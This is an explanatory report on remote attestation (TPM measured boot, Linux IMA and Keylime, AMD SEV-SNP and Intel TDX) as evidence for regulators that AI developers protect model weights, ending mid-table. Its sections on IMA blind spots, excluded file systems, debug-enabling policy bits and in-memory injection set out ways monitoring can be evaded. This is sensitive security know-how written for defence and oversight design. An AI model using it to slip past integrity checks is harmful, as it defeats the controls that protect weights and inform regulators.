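# Remote attestation of system configurations as evidence for regulators

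## What is remote attestation, and why would a regulator want it?

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a computer sends signed evidence of its hardware and software state to a remote party, which checks the evidence before deciding how far to trust the machine. A company can use it to keep compromised laptops off its network. A manufacturer can use it to protect a machine-learning model on devices it has sold. Each device receives the key that decrypts the model only after proving its state to the manufacturer's server. A newer question is whether the same procedure could help a government judge the security of an AI developer.

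The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the thing to protect. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why thieves would want them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas running a model costs, by RAND's estimate, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who has the weights and knows or can infer the model's architecture needs little else, and can run the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

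Suppose a regulator asks a developer whether its weights are well protected. The developer can say yes in a letter, which the regulator cannot check, or hand over its network diagrams, firmware versions and access lists, which would help a thief. RAND accepts that AI companies hold security information they cannot "responsibly communicate externally". It also holds that policymakers need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security, because one security team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences far outside the company.

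Attestation is attractive here because the statement comes from a different source, a chip in the server that signs a short record of what the server has started. The regulator can request a new record later without sending an inspector. The record is mostly hashes, which do not directly state the configuration. Weights also suit the method better than some other secrets because they are files on particular machines. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later companion study, deals with research ideas that a person can give away in a brief conversation, which no server record would show.

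### What the signed record consists of

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in a thousand-page document produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second document with the same hash. A hash of a piece of software or configuration, taken before the computer uses it, is called a measurement.

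A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The device signs a message with a private key that stays inside it, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. A successful check shows that the message was signed with that private key and that not even one word has changed since.

Without a chain of certificates, a verifier learns only that some key signed the hash, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. The manufacturer's root key signs the certificate of a factory key, which signs the certificate of the chip's key. A verifier who trusts the root key can follow this chain to confirm that the chip's key is authentic.

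A genuine record may be old. The verifier therefore sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the device signs it together with the measurements. This proves that the device signed after the verifier sent the nonce, just as a photograph of someone holding today's newspaper shows that it was not taken before today. The measurements themselves could still be months old if the server took them at start-up.

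Each program can measure the next one before starting it, but no earlier component can check the first one, which is called the root of trust. In a simple device, the root of trust is start-up code that the factory fixed in read-only memory. The verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that this code is trustworthy.

Put together, the exchange is short. For software *s*, the device computes the measurement *m* = H(*s*), receives the nonce *n*, and returns *m*, *n* and a signature over both. The verifier accepts if four tests succeed:

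- a certificate chain links the device's public key to a manufacturer's root key that the verifier already trusts;
- the signature on (*m*, *n*) is valid under that public key;
- *n* is the number the verifier has just sent;
- *m* belongs to the set of reference values, the measurements that the verifier expects from approved software.

None of the four tests concerns the quality of *s*. Someone has to judge that beforehand, when choosing the reference values.

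### Who plays which part

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which produces most internet standards, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. Its terms describe roles, and one organisation may hold several. The table compares a customer who checks a cloud operator with a regulator who checks an AI developer.

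| Role | What it does | Customer checks cloud operator | Regulator checks developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The operator's server | A server that the developer owns or rents |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result | The customer, or a service it has chosen | The regulator's own laboratory, an accredited auditor or a commercial service |
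| Relying party | Acts on the result | The customer | The regulator |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker | The chip maker, which may be the developer itself |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the measurements of acceptable software | The customer, for its own software | The developer, for its own software |

The verifier applies one policy to the evidence, and the relying party applies another to the verifier's result. For example, an auditor might certify that a server runs an approved system, but the regulator might still consider that system too weak for the model in question. The result can be a yes or no, or it can include details for the relying party to weigh.

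In the passport model, one of two message patterns that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the relying party, much as a citizen gets a passport from a passport office and later presents it at a border. An AI developer would send its evidence to the auditor and pass the auditor's signed result to the regulator. To stop the developer from presenting an outdated result, the regulator can require an expiry date or send its own nonce.

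In the background-check model, the attester sends the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and gets the result back, much as an employer asks a former employer about an applicant. A regulator acting as the relying party would control the exchange, but the evidence would pass through its systems. Attackers could use that evidence to find servers with weak firmware, so a regulator that collected it from every large developer would become a target. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping reference values and appraisal policies confidential too.

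The passport model therefore seems better for a regulator that wants to hold as little as possible, provided it has a say in choosing the verifier. If the developer picks and pays the verifier, the regulator still has only a letter of assurance to rely on.

### The cloud customer's advantages

Attestation in the cloud commonly serves customers who rent machines. Bursell, the executive director of an industry consortium, gives an example in his talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. He does not trust a man called Phil to leave a program alone, so he asks Phil to run it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. Phil reports that he has done so, but Bursell has no reason to believe him. The chip therefore has to measure the program and sign the measurement with a key that can be traced to the chip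 maker.

The customer is in a strong position because he wrote or chose the program. He has some idea of what it does and can compute the expected hash himself. Phil owns the hardware but supplies neither the software nor the expected hash. The chip maker is a third company with no obvious reason to lie for Phil. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body that writes the TPM specifications for security chips, treats this separation of vendor and operator as a protection against collusion. It adds that the separation is weakening as cloud providers make more of their own chips.

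A regulator has few of these advantages. The developer under examination owns or controls the machines, writes the software and supplies the reference values. A match shows that the developer runs the program it declared, but the hashes would still match if that program copied the weights to an open file share every night. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter the reference values or the appraisal policy compromises the integrity of the process, and in the regulatory case the developer normally writes the reference values itself. As a remedy, the Trusted Computing Group proposes tying each hash to an audit of the software behind it, or publishing the software for anyone to inspect. Few developers would publish the code that guards their weights, so most would have to rely on the audit.

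The hardware must also resist tampering by its owner. Critics fiercely attacked trusted computing, the movement from which remote attestation grew, because it secures a machine against its own owner. The free-software activist Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing". Some opponents asked for an override that would let owners decide what their machines attest to. Such an override would make the evidence worthless to a regulator, because the owner's claims are what the regulator needs to check.

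Still, the developer shares some of the regulator's interests, since it has commercial reasons to keep thieves out. Its servers may have drifted from their approved settings, or an intruder may have altered them, without anyone in the company knowing. Attestation can reveal some of these changes to both the developer and the regulator. A developer that knows its security is poor and wants to appear compliant is a harder case, because evidence that works well for an honest but careless company may do little against deliberate deception.

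### Secure against whom

A claim that weights are secure means little unless it specifies which attackers they are secure against. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the most capable attacker a system can probably stop, and gave each level a benchmark of concrete measures. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has every measure from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers the system should thwart | A related measure in RAND's benchmark |
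|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Devices with a hardware root of trust |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attackers who make a moderate effort | Continuous monitoring of critical security settings |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Frequent comparison of systems with an approved baseline |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | TEEs that protect the weights while in use |
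| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Formal verification of key hardware components |

At every level, from the lowest up, the right-hand column includes measures that attestation could report on, which is why the idea comes up so readily in this debate. But these measures are a small part of each benchmark, which also covers guards, staff vetting, penetration tests and much else.

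A regulator should also be careful about treating the levels as a ready-made rulebook. RAND, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, states that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) began to turn the level into a standard for AI data centres.

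### From a valid signature to safe weights

A regulator who receives a valid record and concludes that the weights are secure makes five inferences on the way.

1. The signature comes from genuine hardware. The certificate chain supports this only as long as the private keys have stayed private. As Gloria Z notes, anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle sign reports of any measurements without having the chip.
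2. The measurement identifies the software. A hash covers what went into it and nothing more. If a program reads a settings file that the machine never measured, its behaviour can change while the hash stays the same.
3. That software, with its settings, is secure. A perfectly identified program may contain a flaw, or an access rule that admits too many people. RAND lists incorrect configuration among the ways in which attackers bypass the main defences altogether.
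4. The evidence covers every system able to read the weights. Gloria Z describes a host that starts a second virtual machine, free of all monitoring, beside the attested one; neither can see the other. A forgotten backup on an old server raises the same problem.
5. The people, networks and procedures around those systems are sound. RAND's 38 routes to the weights include bribery, extortion and the placing of agents as job candidates. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes SL5 as cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security together, and a server's record of its own software reaches only part of that.

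The conclusion depends on all five inferences. A regulator who is 90 percent confident of each one, given the ones before it, should be about 59 percent confident of them all (0.9 to the fifth power). Better evidence for one inference does little to make up for a weak one. For example, even if every attested server is in perfect order, a thief could steal the weights from an unlisted machine where an employee keeps a copy.

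## How does a server record its own start-up and sign the record?

Servers usually attest with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or piece of firmware that stores measurements and signs them. While the machine starts, ordinary software sends the TPM one measurement after another, a process called measured boot. The TPM does not inspect the server's disk or memory itself, so the signed record is accurate only if that software sends correct measurements.

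### From the first code to the kernel

In measured boot, each component hashes the next one before handing over control. On a Linux server the sequence is roughly this:

1. The processor begins with the root of trust, a small block of start-up code that the maker has protected against change. This code hashes the main firmware and sends the hash to the TPM.
2. The firmware, which on current servers follows a standard called UEFI, initialises the hardware. It measures its own settings, any code stored on plug-in cards, and the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system.
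3. The bootloader measures the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the options it passes to the kernel, known as the command line. It or the kernel also measures the initial file system, a temporary set of files with which the kernel finds and unlocks the real disks.
4. The kernel starts, and programs in the initial file system unlock the disks and launch the server's services. Some of these programs send further measurements.

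If an intruder replaces the bootloader, the firmware hashes the replacement and records the hash in the TPM before running it. The replacement can then record a false hash for the kernel, but it cannot remove its own. A verifier should therefore read the record from the beginning and stop relying on it at the first unknown hash.

The first step needs hardware support. *Attestation Security*, part of the manual for the open-source attestation tool Keylime, gives an example in which a small separate computer on the motherboard authenticates the firmware before loading it. A virtual machine in a public cloud typically has no equivalent. Its TPM is often a program that the cloud provider runs, and the customer has to trust the provider's entire infrastructure. Confidential virtual machines, the subject of the next section, are meant to reduce that dependence.

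### The extend rule

A TPM has little memory, so it does not keep the measurements as a list. It has 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each as long as one hash. Software cannot write to them directly and can only ask the TPM to extend one:

new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

The two bars mean that the TPM joins the values end to end before hashing them. A restart resets the registers, normally to zero for those used during start-up.

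Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses three-digit ones and a toy function H. The firmware's measurement is 412, the bootloader's is 087 and the kernel's is 935. All three go into one register, which starts at 000. For each measurement, H multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. An altered bootloader would have the measurement 530 instead of 087.

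| Step | Approved start-up | Altered bootloader | Kernel measured before bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 × 0 + 412 gives 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 gives 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 gives 412 |
| Second | 7 × 412 + 87 = 2971 gives 971 | 7 × 412 + 530 = 3414 gives 414 | 7 × 412 + 935 = 3819 gives 819 |
| Third | 7 × 971 + 935 = 7732 gives **732** | 7 × 414 + 935 = 3833 gives **833** | 7 × 819 + 87 = 5820 gives **820** |

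The final value changes if one component changes, and also if the same components arrive in a different order.

The toy function has a weakness that a real hash function must not have. After the altered bootloader brings the register to 414, the intruder can extend it with 834 to reach the approved 732. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number. Restarting the server does not help either, because the firmware measures the altered bootloader again. Attackers have reset some TPM chips without restarting the machine, an attack covered in the section on forged evidence.

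### What the registers hold

The Trusted Computing Group reserves registers 0 to 7 for the firmware and 8 to 15 for the operating system. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists how Linux software uses them. The table shows the main registers and, for each, a harmless event that changes its value.

| PCR | What goes into it | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware code | A firmware update |
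| 1 | Firmware settings and hardware configuration | A new processor or memory module |
| 2 | Code on plug-in cards | A different card |
| 4 | Bootloader and additional drivers | A bootloader update |
| 5 | The disk's partition table | A new partition |
| 7 | Secure Boot state, including the accepted certificates | Switching Secure Boot on or off, or updating certificates |
| 8 and 9 | With the common bootloader GRUB: its commands and the kernel command line (8), and the files it reads, including the kernel (9) | A kernel update or a new start-up option |
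| 10 | Files that the kernel measures while the machine runs | Almost any activity |
| 11 | Kernel and initial file system, where one file combines them | A kernel update |
| 12 | Kernel command line, with some other bootloaders | A new start-up option |
| 15 | Identity of the machine and its main file systems and, optionally, the disk encryption key | A reinstallation |

A verifier can learn little from a register's value alone, so the firmware and the operating system also keep an event log, a list with one entry for every extension. The log needs no protection because the verifier can check it by replay. The verifier starts from zero, applies the extend rule to each entry in turn, and compares the results with the values that the TPM has signed. In the toy example, a log with the entries 412, 087 and 935 replays to 732. If the signed register holds 833, the log is false. Once the log matches,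 the verifier can compare its entries with the reference values.

Replaying the log cannot reveal a component that nobody measured, since it would be absent from both the log and the register. Lacko and Švenda (2026) showed in *TPMSpy* that this is a practical worry when they examined how real operating systems use the TPM. They ran each system in a virtual machine with a software TPM and used a relay program to capture every command between the two. They then compared the commands with the event logs and with the documentation of systemd, the program that starts services on most major Linux distributions. The comparison covered versions from 2020 to 2025, with 1,000 start-ups of each version on one distribution.

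The entries in the main event log matched the captured commands. But systemd's later measurements and the kernel's file measurements were in two other files, so a verifier that requested only the main log could not replay registers 10, 11 or 15.

The documentation was less reliable. The systemd bootloader had measured the kernel command line since 2016, but its developers first documented this in 2021, and they later moved the measurement from register 8 to register 12. On one Fedora 43 set-up, the command line was not measured in register 12, although the documentation specified that it should be. A regulator who wants to know which options a kernel started with has to find out whether that particular version records them, and where. For closed-source firmware and for Windows, Lacko and Švenda found no documentation precise enough for the same comparison.

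### Secure Boot refuses, measured boot records

Secure Boot is a UEFI feature that checks the digital signature of each start-up component before running it. If no accepted key produced the signature, start-up normally halts. Many machines also use measured boot, which records a hash of each component but doesn't block any of them. A malicious bootloader would still run, but its hash would stay in register 4 for a verifier to find later.

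Secure Boot works immediately and needs no outside party, but it accepts any validly signed component, however old. Attackers have exploited this by replacing a current bootloader with an earlier release that had a known flaw. Vendors cannot easily revoke the signing key, because many legitimate systems would then fail to start. The Keylime developers therefore recommend that verifiers check the bootloader's hash against a list of current releases instead of relying on Secure Boot.

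The same caution applies to register 7. It can show that Secure Boot was on and which certificates the firmware accepted. But a developer who owns the server can usually install its own certificate, and Secure Boot will then allow any software the developer has signed. The register is still useful against an outside intruder who doesn't have the developer's signing key.

### The quote, field by field

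To obtain signed evidence, the verifier sends a nonce and a list of registers. The TPM fills in a short data structure, called a quote, and signs it. The TPM 2.0 specification gives it these fields:

| Field | Contents | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and type | A fixed value for data that the TPM itself generated, and a code for a quote | That software on the server did not compose the statement |
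| Signer | The name of the signing key | That the expected key signed |
| Extra data | The nonce, or a hash that includes it | That the quote is fresh |
| Clock information | Milliseconds of powered time, a count of full restarts, a count of resumptions from sleep or hibernation, and a flag for an unreliable clock | Whether the server restarted between two quotes |
| Firmware version | The version of the TPM's own firmware | Whether the TPM has a known flaw |
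| PCR selection | The list of registers | That the quote covers every register requested |
| PCR digest | One hash over the values of those registers | That the values or logs supplied alongside are correct |

The signature covers all these fields. Because the quote holds only a digest, the server sends the register values or the event log separately, and the verifier recomputes the digest from them. The verifier should also check which registers were selected, because even a genuine, fresh quote over register 0 alone provides no evidence about the kernel.

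The restart counter can reveal a gap between two good quotes. If a server's quotes at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. both match the reference values but the counter has risen by two, the server has restarted twice and could have run any operating system between those restarts.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) filled the extra-data field with a hash of the nonce and the measurement of a running application, so that one signature covered both. The prototype produces this evidence whenever the application opens an encrypted connection. The median connection took 1,301 milliseconds to set up, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for an ordinary one. Part of the difference came from creating a new key and obtaining a second quote from the processor. That delay is acceptable once per session but not for every file that a storage server delivers.

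### Tying the quote to one TPM

Two keys connect the quote to a particular chip. The endorsement key identifies the TPM, and the manufacturer usually supplies a certificate for it. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring firmware, explains that a TPM cannot sign quotes with its endorsement key. The TPM creates a separate attestation key to sign them, and the verifier must confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM.

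The verifier uses a challenge to check that the attestation key belongs to the same TPM as the endorsement key. It encrypts a random secret under the endorsement key and includes the name of the attestation key in the message. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both keys, so once the verifier receives the right secret, it can accept later quotes signed with the attestation key as coming from that TPM. The attestation key is also restricted, which means the TPM will not use it to sign outside data that begins with the marker for the TPM's own statements. Software on the server therefore cannot write a false quote and get it signed.

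All of this identifies a chip, but not the server that contains it. By design, the endorsement certificate holds no information about the server. According to Keylime, the TPM specification requires someone to establish the link between chip and server before relying on a quote, but provides no built-in way to do so. The owner can keep an inventory that matches chips to servers, or use a certificate from the server's manufacturer that includes a serial number. A regulator that relies on the developer's inventory must trust the developer about which server answered.

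### Measuring files after start-up

A storage server may run for months between restarts, so Linux continues the record after start-up with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that dates from 2004 (*PDRIMA*, 2025). When a program runs or opens a file that the IMA policy covers, the kernel hashes the file, adds an entry to a separate log and extends register 10. Programs run in a different order from day to day, so a verifier can rarely predict the register's value and needs the log to interpret it.

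Someone must also collect the evidence regularly, and Keylime automates this. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory originally developed Keylime, and Red Hat now develops it for its own products, according to *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024). *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes the exchange between Keylime's verifier and its agent, a program on the server. The verifier sends the agent a nonce and a list of registers, and the agent returns a quote with the start-up log and the IMA log. The verifier checks the signature, replays the logs against the registers and compares the entries with a policy, which in its simplest form is a list of hashes of files in their approved state. The verifier repeats the exchange at intervals. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy*, a server can send just the entries added since the last quote, so the verifier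 need not process the whole log every time.

In an experiment in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), the researchers ran a script that was not on the approved list. Keylime could detect such a violation in less than a second, and the other servers dropped their encrypted connections to the affected machine within about three seconds.

A regulator may also need to know what state the server was in at an earlier date. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes recording attestations so that an auditor can review them later. Its design stores the policy in force and the link between each endorsement key and attestation key in a tamper-resistant, public-style ledger, because an old quote is of little use if someone can later change the list of approved hashes. If an attacker compromises the component that registers the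 keys, all records that depend on a false registration become unreliable, but the ledger helps auditors identify those records.

IMA's record has gaps that matter for stolen weights. Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, described several in a February 2025 message to Linux kernel developers. His group had found them while testing Keylime. IMA normally logs an unchanged file only once per start-up. So if an intruder runs a malicious program in a directory that Keylime's policy ignores, then moves it elsewhere on the same file system and runs it again, IMA adds no new entry. IMA also adds no entry when someone runs an old, vulnerable version of a program that was logged before an update replaced it.

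IMA can measure a script that a user runs directly, but if the user passes the same script to an interpreter such as Python, IMA may measure only the interpreter, which is an approved program. A very short script that copies a file of weights could therefore go unmeasured. An administrator can tell IMA to measure every file that programs read, but Wang doubted that the result would be manageable or fast enough.

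Policies also exclude whole file systems. The demonstration policy in Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* excludes tmpfs, which keeps its files in memory, so a program started from tmpfs would leave no entry. A regulator who receives a passing result should therefore also ask for the policy used to produce it.

### False alarms after updates

A verifier that compares hashes cannot distinguish an unknown file left by an intruder from one installed by a system administrator. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes how this causes a false alarm. An administrator installs a software package, whose installation scripts change the operating system's configuration. At the next attestation, the monitoring system finds unknown measurements and classifies the server as compromised. Updates to the firmware, bootloader or kernel cause the same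 problem in the start-up registers.

Current tools also raise false alarms. In a 2025 case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues, as summarised by Sasaki and colleagues, unexpected operating-system updates made attestation fail on machines that nobody had attacked. The study also identified five vulnerabilities through which an attacker could evade IMA-based detection. Policies that the operator generates automatically as software changes reduced both problems. The summary gives no rate of false alarms, so a regulator cannot use it to estimate what share of failed checks would come from routine maintenance.

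One remedy is to obtain the new hashes before the update arrives. The Linux distribution openEuler supplies lists of file hashes so that administrators can install and upgrade packages while checks remain active, according to its *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*. The mechanism depends on attackers being unable to alter the kernel memory that holds these lists. A regulator could similarly ask a developer to register new reference values before each planned update. Urgent security fixes would still be awkward, since requiring registration first could delay them, but allowing it later would let the developer approve unfamiliar software after installing it.

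Operators who receive an alarm after every update also have a reason to exempt more directories from checking. Each exemption makes the alarms rarer and gives an intruder another place to put a program. A low failure rate can therefore come from a well-run server or from a policy that checks very little.

### What a good quote from a storage server shows

Suppose a verifier requests a quote from a server that stores model weights, and every signature, log and hash matches. If the measuring software recorded everything accurately and the hardware was intact, the verifier knows that a TPM from a known manufacturer signed the record after receiving the nonce. The verifier also knows that approved firmware started an approved bootloader with Secure Boot on, and that an approved kernel started with known options, such as one that makes it reject unsigned kernel modules (pieces of code that administrators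 can add to a running kernel). Every file that IMA has measured since then is on the approved list, and the restart counter shows whether the server has restarted since the previous quote.

The quote does not show that the approved settings are wise, which a later section discusses. It also leaves out most of what happens in memory. IMA hashes a file when a program opens it, but the running program can change afterwards while the file stays the same. An attacker might use a malformed request to exploit a flaw in the approved storage service and insert new instructions into its memory. Those instructions could read the weights after the service has decrypted them. Because the attacker has opened no unapproved file, register 10 gains no suspicious entry and the next quote still passes verification. If the attacker takes over the kernel, even later file measurements become unreliable, because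 IMA is part of the kernel.

Pendergrass and McGill (2013) describe a technique for measuring running software directly, developed with the research directorate of the US National Security Agency. It periodically collects evidence about a program's state and sends it to a separate component for evaluation. Such checks can catch some changes that a file hash misses. They are harder to set up than a list of approved files, because a healthy program's memory changes constantly and the evaluator must distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. They may also miss an attack that begins and ends between two checks.

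## What do confidential virtual machines and GPUs attest?

A confidential virtual machine (VM) can obtain a signed report that identifies the software it started from, the rules it runs under and the processor it runs on. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs, which run many AI models, can sign a similar report about their own firmware. The chip makers certify the signing keys, so neither report needs a TPM.

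### Taking the host out of the trusted computing base

A server often runs several VMs under a hypervisor, the program that starts them and divides the hardware among them. An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of every VM it runs. If one of those VMs decrypts model weights, a verifier relying on the server's TPM quote has to assess the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the administrators' tools as well as the VM. They are all part of the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components that must work correctly for the weights to stay secret.

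A TEE makes that set smaller. The processor encrypts the confidential VM's memory with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor can still start and stop the VM, but it can read only ciphertext from the VM's memory, and the hardware blocks or detects attempts to change the contents. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) lists what AMD assumes a hostile cloud provider might use, including a malicious hypervisor, rogue devices and an altered start-up image. The customer relies on the provider only to keep the VM running. Cohere, an AI company that serves models from confidential VMs, says in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that the encryption also protects against memory dumps.

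A TEE does not restrict the software inside the VM, which the developer under examination may have written. The malformed request described in the previous section would still work, because it arrives through the VM's own network connection and the injected instructions run inside the protected memory.

Still, an administrator or intruder who controls the host can no longer simply read the weights out of the VM. The auditor also has one VM image to examine instead of all the software on the server. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a guide to confidential inference, notes that this holds only if every component that can access the unencrypted weights is inside the attested boundary. A backup program on the host that received unencrypted copies would violate this condition.

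### The AMD SEV-SNP report

AMD calls its technology SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization, Secure Nested Paging). A small security processor on the same chip as the main cores measures the VM while the hypervisor launches it. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes the sequence:

1. The hypervisor asks the security processor to begin a launch and passes on the guest policy, a set of rules for this VM.
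2. The hypervisor hands over the VM's initial memory contents page by page, and the security processor adds each page to a running hash.
3. The hypervisor ends the launch. The security processor fixes the hash as the launch measurement, and only then can the VM run.

The security processor hashes the memory directly, whereas a TPM relies on measurements that ordinary software sends it. If a hypervisor adds, changes or leaves out a page, the launch measurement therefore changes.

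The running VM can request a report at any time. During the launch, the security processor places secret keys in the VM's encrypted memory, and the VM uses them to encrypt its requests. The hypervisor carries these messages but cannot read them. The report has these main fields:

| Field | Contents | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | A 384-bit hash of the VM's initial memory | That the VM started from the expected image |
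| Guest policy | Rules that nobody can change after the launch | That debugging is off and the other rules are acceptable |
| Report data | 512 bits that the VM chooses | That they match the nonce, or a hash of the nonce and the VM's public key |
| Privilege level | Which of four levels inside the VM requested the report | That a trusted part of the VM requested it |
| Chip identifier | A number unique to the processor | That the verifier expects this processor |
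| TCB versions | Security version numbers of the processor's microcode and security firmware | That none of them has a known flaw |
| Platform information | Settings of the whole processor, such as whether each core runs two threads | That the settings meet the verifier's policy |

The launch measurement covers a VM's initial memory, which may hold little more than the VM's own firmware. AWS describes the measurement as a way to validate the initial boot code. The kernel and the storage service then load from a disk, and SEV-SNP has no register for recording them. In that case, a verifier that receives only the launch measurement can tell which firmware started but not which operating system. One remedy is to include hashes of the kernel, its command line and the initial file system in the initial memory, so that the firmware can refuse files that don't match. Another is to run a virtual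 TPM inside the VM's protected memory and record the later components there, as the 2023 work on e-vTPMs did.

The guest policy is a 64-bit number in which individual bits turn rules on or off. The hexadecimal value 0x30000 allows two threads per core and forbids debugging, while 0xB0000 allows both. If the policy allows debugging, the hypervisor can ask the security processor to decrypt the VM's memory. The launch measurement and the signature would be valid in either case, so a verifier that ignored the policy field could approve a VM whose host can read the weights.

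Another bit in the policy allows a migration agent, a separate VM that can move the original VM to another server. AMD counts the agent as part of the original VM's TCB and advises verifiers to check the agent's report too. For a server that holds weights, a regulator could require a policy that forbids migration agents.

The report data field shows that the evidence is fresh and ties it to an encrypted connection. The VM creates a key pair, hashes the verifier's nonce together with the public key, and places the hash in the field. A valid signature on the report then proves that the public key came from the VM the report describes. Without the public key in the hash, an attacker could forward a genuine report from a well-configured VM and then use a different machine for the connection.

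### How AMD ties the key to the firmware version

The security processor signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). It derives this key from a secret unique to the chip and from the version numbers of the chip's security firmware and microcode, so each firmware version has its own key.

Suppose version 22 of the firmware has a flaw that lets an attacker extract the signing key, and version 23 fixes it. The attacker can sign false reports for version 22. But a chip running version 22 can compute keys only for that version and earlier ones, so the attacker cannot use it to obtain the key for version 23. A verifier that requires version 23 rejects the false reports. The host's owner can make the chip report an older version than it runs, but not a newer one. Cloud providers report an older version to give customers time to fetch new certificates.

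The report also records the firmware version that was current when the VM started. That helps if the owner updated the firmware while the VM was running, because the current version might be sound even though the VM spent its first month on a flawed one.

To check the signature, the verifier downloads a certificate for the VCEK from AMD. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, AMD's root certificate signs an intermediate certificate, which signs the VCEK certificate. An IETF wiki page adds that the VCEK certificate also contains the firmware versions. The verifier can therefore compare them with those in the report.

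Cloud providers can use a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD derives from a secret it keeps for each provider. AWS signs with the chip's own VCEK on machines dedicated to one customer and with a VLEK on shared machines. A VLEK certificate shows that AMD endorses the key but does not tie it to one chip's secret. A regulator that wants to recognise individual servers should therefore prefer the VCEK.

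### Intel TDX: a launch measurement and four registers

Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain. The TDX module, which is software that Intel signs, runs in a special processor mode and controls how the hypervisor interacts with the VM. It computes the launch measurement, called MRTD, from the VM's initial memory, much as AMD's security processor does.

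Unlike SEV-SNP, TDX also provides four registers for later measurements, RTMR0 to RTMR3. They follow the same extend rule as a TPM's PCRs. A Linux VM commonly uses them like this:

| Register | Usual contents |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The VM's firmware, fixed at the end of the launch |
| RTMR0 | The firmware's configuration, including Secure Boot settings and a description of the virtual hardware |
| RTMR1 | The bootloader, or the kernel if the firmware starts it directly |
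| RTMR2 | What the bootloader measures, such as the command line, the initial file system and often the kernel |
| RTMR3 | Free for applications and later measurements |

The TDX module computes MRTD, but software inside the VM sends the measurements for the four registers. As in measured boot, those measurements are only as reliable as the software that sends them, and the verifier needs an event log to interpret them. False alarms are a problem here too, because RTMR0 can change when an administrator gives the VM more memory.

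The VM's evidence also includes 512 bits of report data, a setting that shows whether debugging is on, and the measurement and version of the TDX module. TDX signs all this in two stages:

1. The VM asks the TDX module for a report. The processor attaches an authentication tag that only the same machine can check.
2. The VM sends the report through the host to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in an older kind of TEE called SGX.
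3. The quoting enclave has the processor check the tag, then signs the report with an attestation key. The signed result is a quote.
4. A certificate chain connects the attestation key to a key that Intel has certified for this machine, and from there to Intel's root certificate.

The host can refuse to deliver the report, but it cannot alter it without invalidating the tag.

### Looking up the TCB status

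The quote contains version numbers for the processor's microcode, the TDX module and other components. To interpret them, the verifier downloads a signed list from Intel for that type of processor and finds the status that matches:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Up to date | The machine has the security updates that Intel requires |
| Software hardening needed | The machine is updated, but the software in the VM may need its own protection against a known flaw |
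| Configuration needed | The machine is updated, but a setting may leave it exposed |
| Out of date | The machine lacks a security update |
| Revoked | Verifiers should no longer trust the machine at this level |

The same quote can therefore receive a different status later. If Intel discloses a flaw on Tuesday and updates its list, a quote that was up to date on Monday can become out of date without any change to the server. A regulator who keeps old results should store the list with them. The regulator also needs a rule for the middle statuses. A developer could reasonably claim that its software already contains the necessary protection, and the quote alone would not show whether that is true.

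### TPM, SEV-SNP and TDX side by side

| | TPM | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
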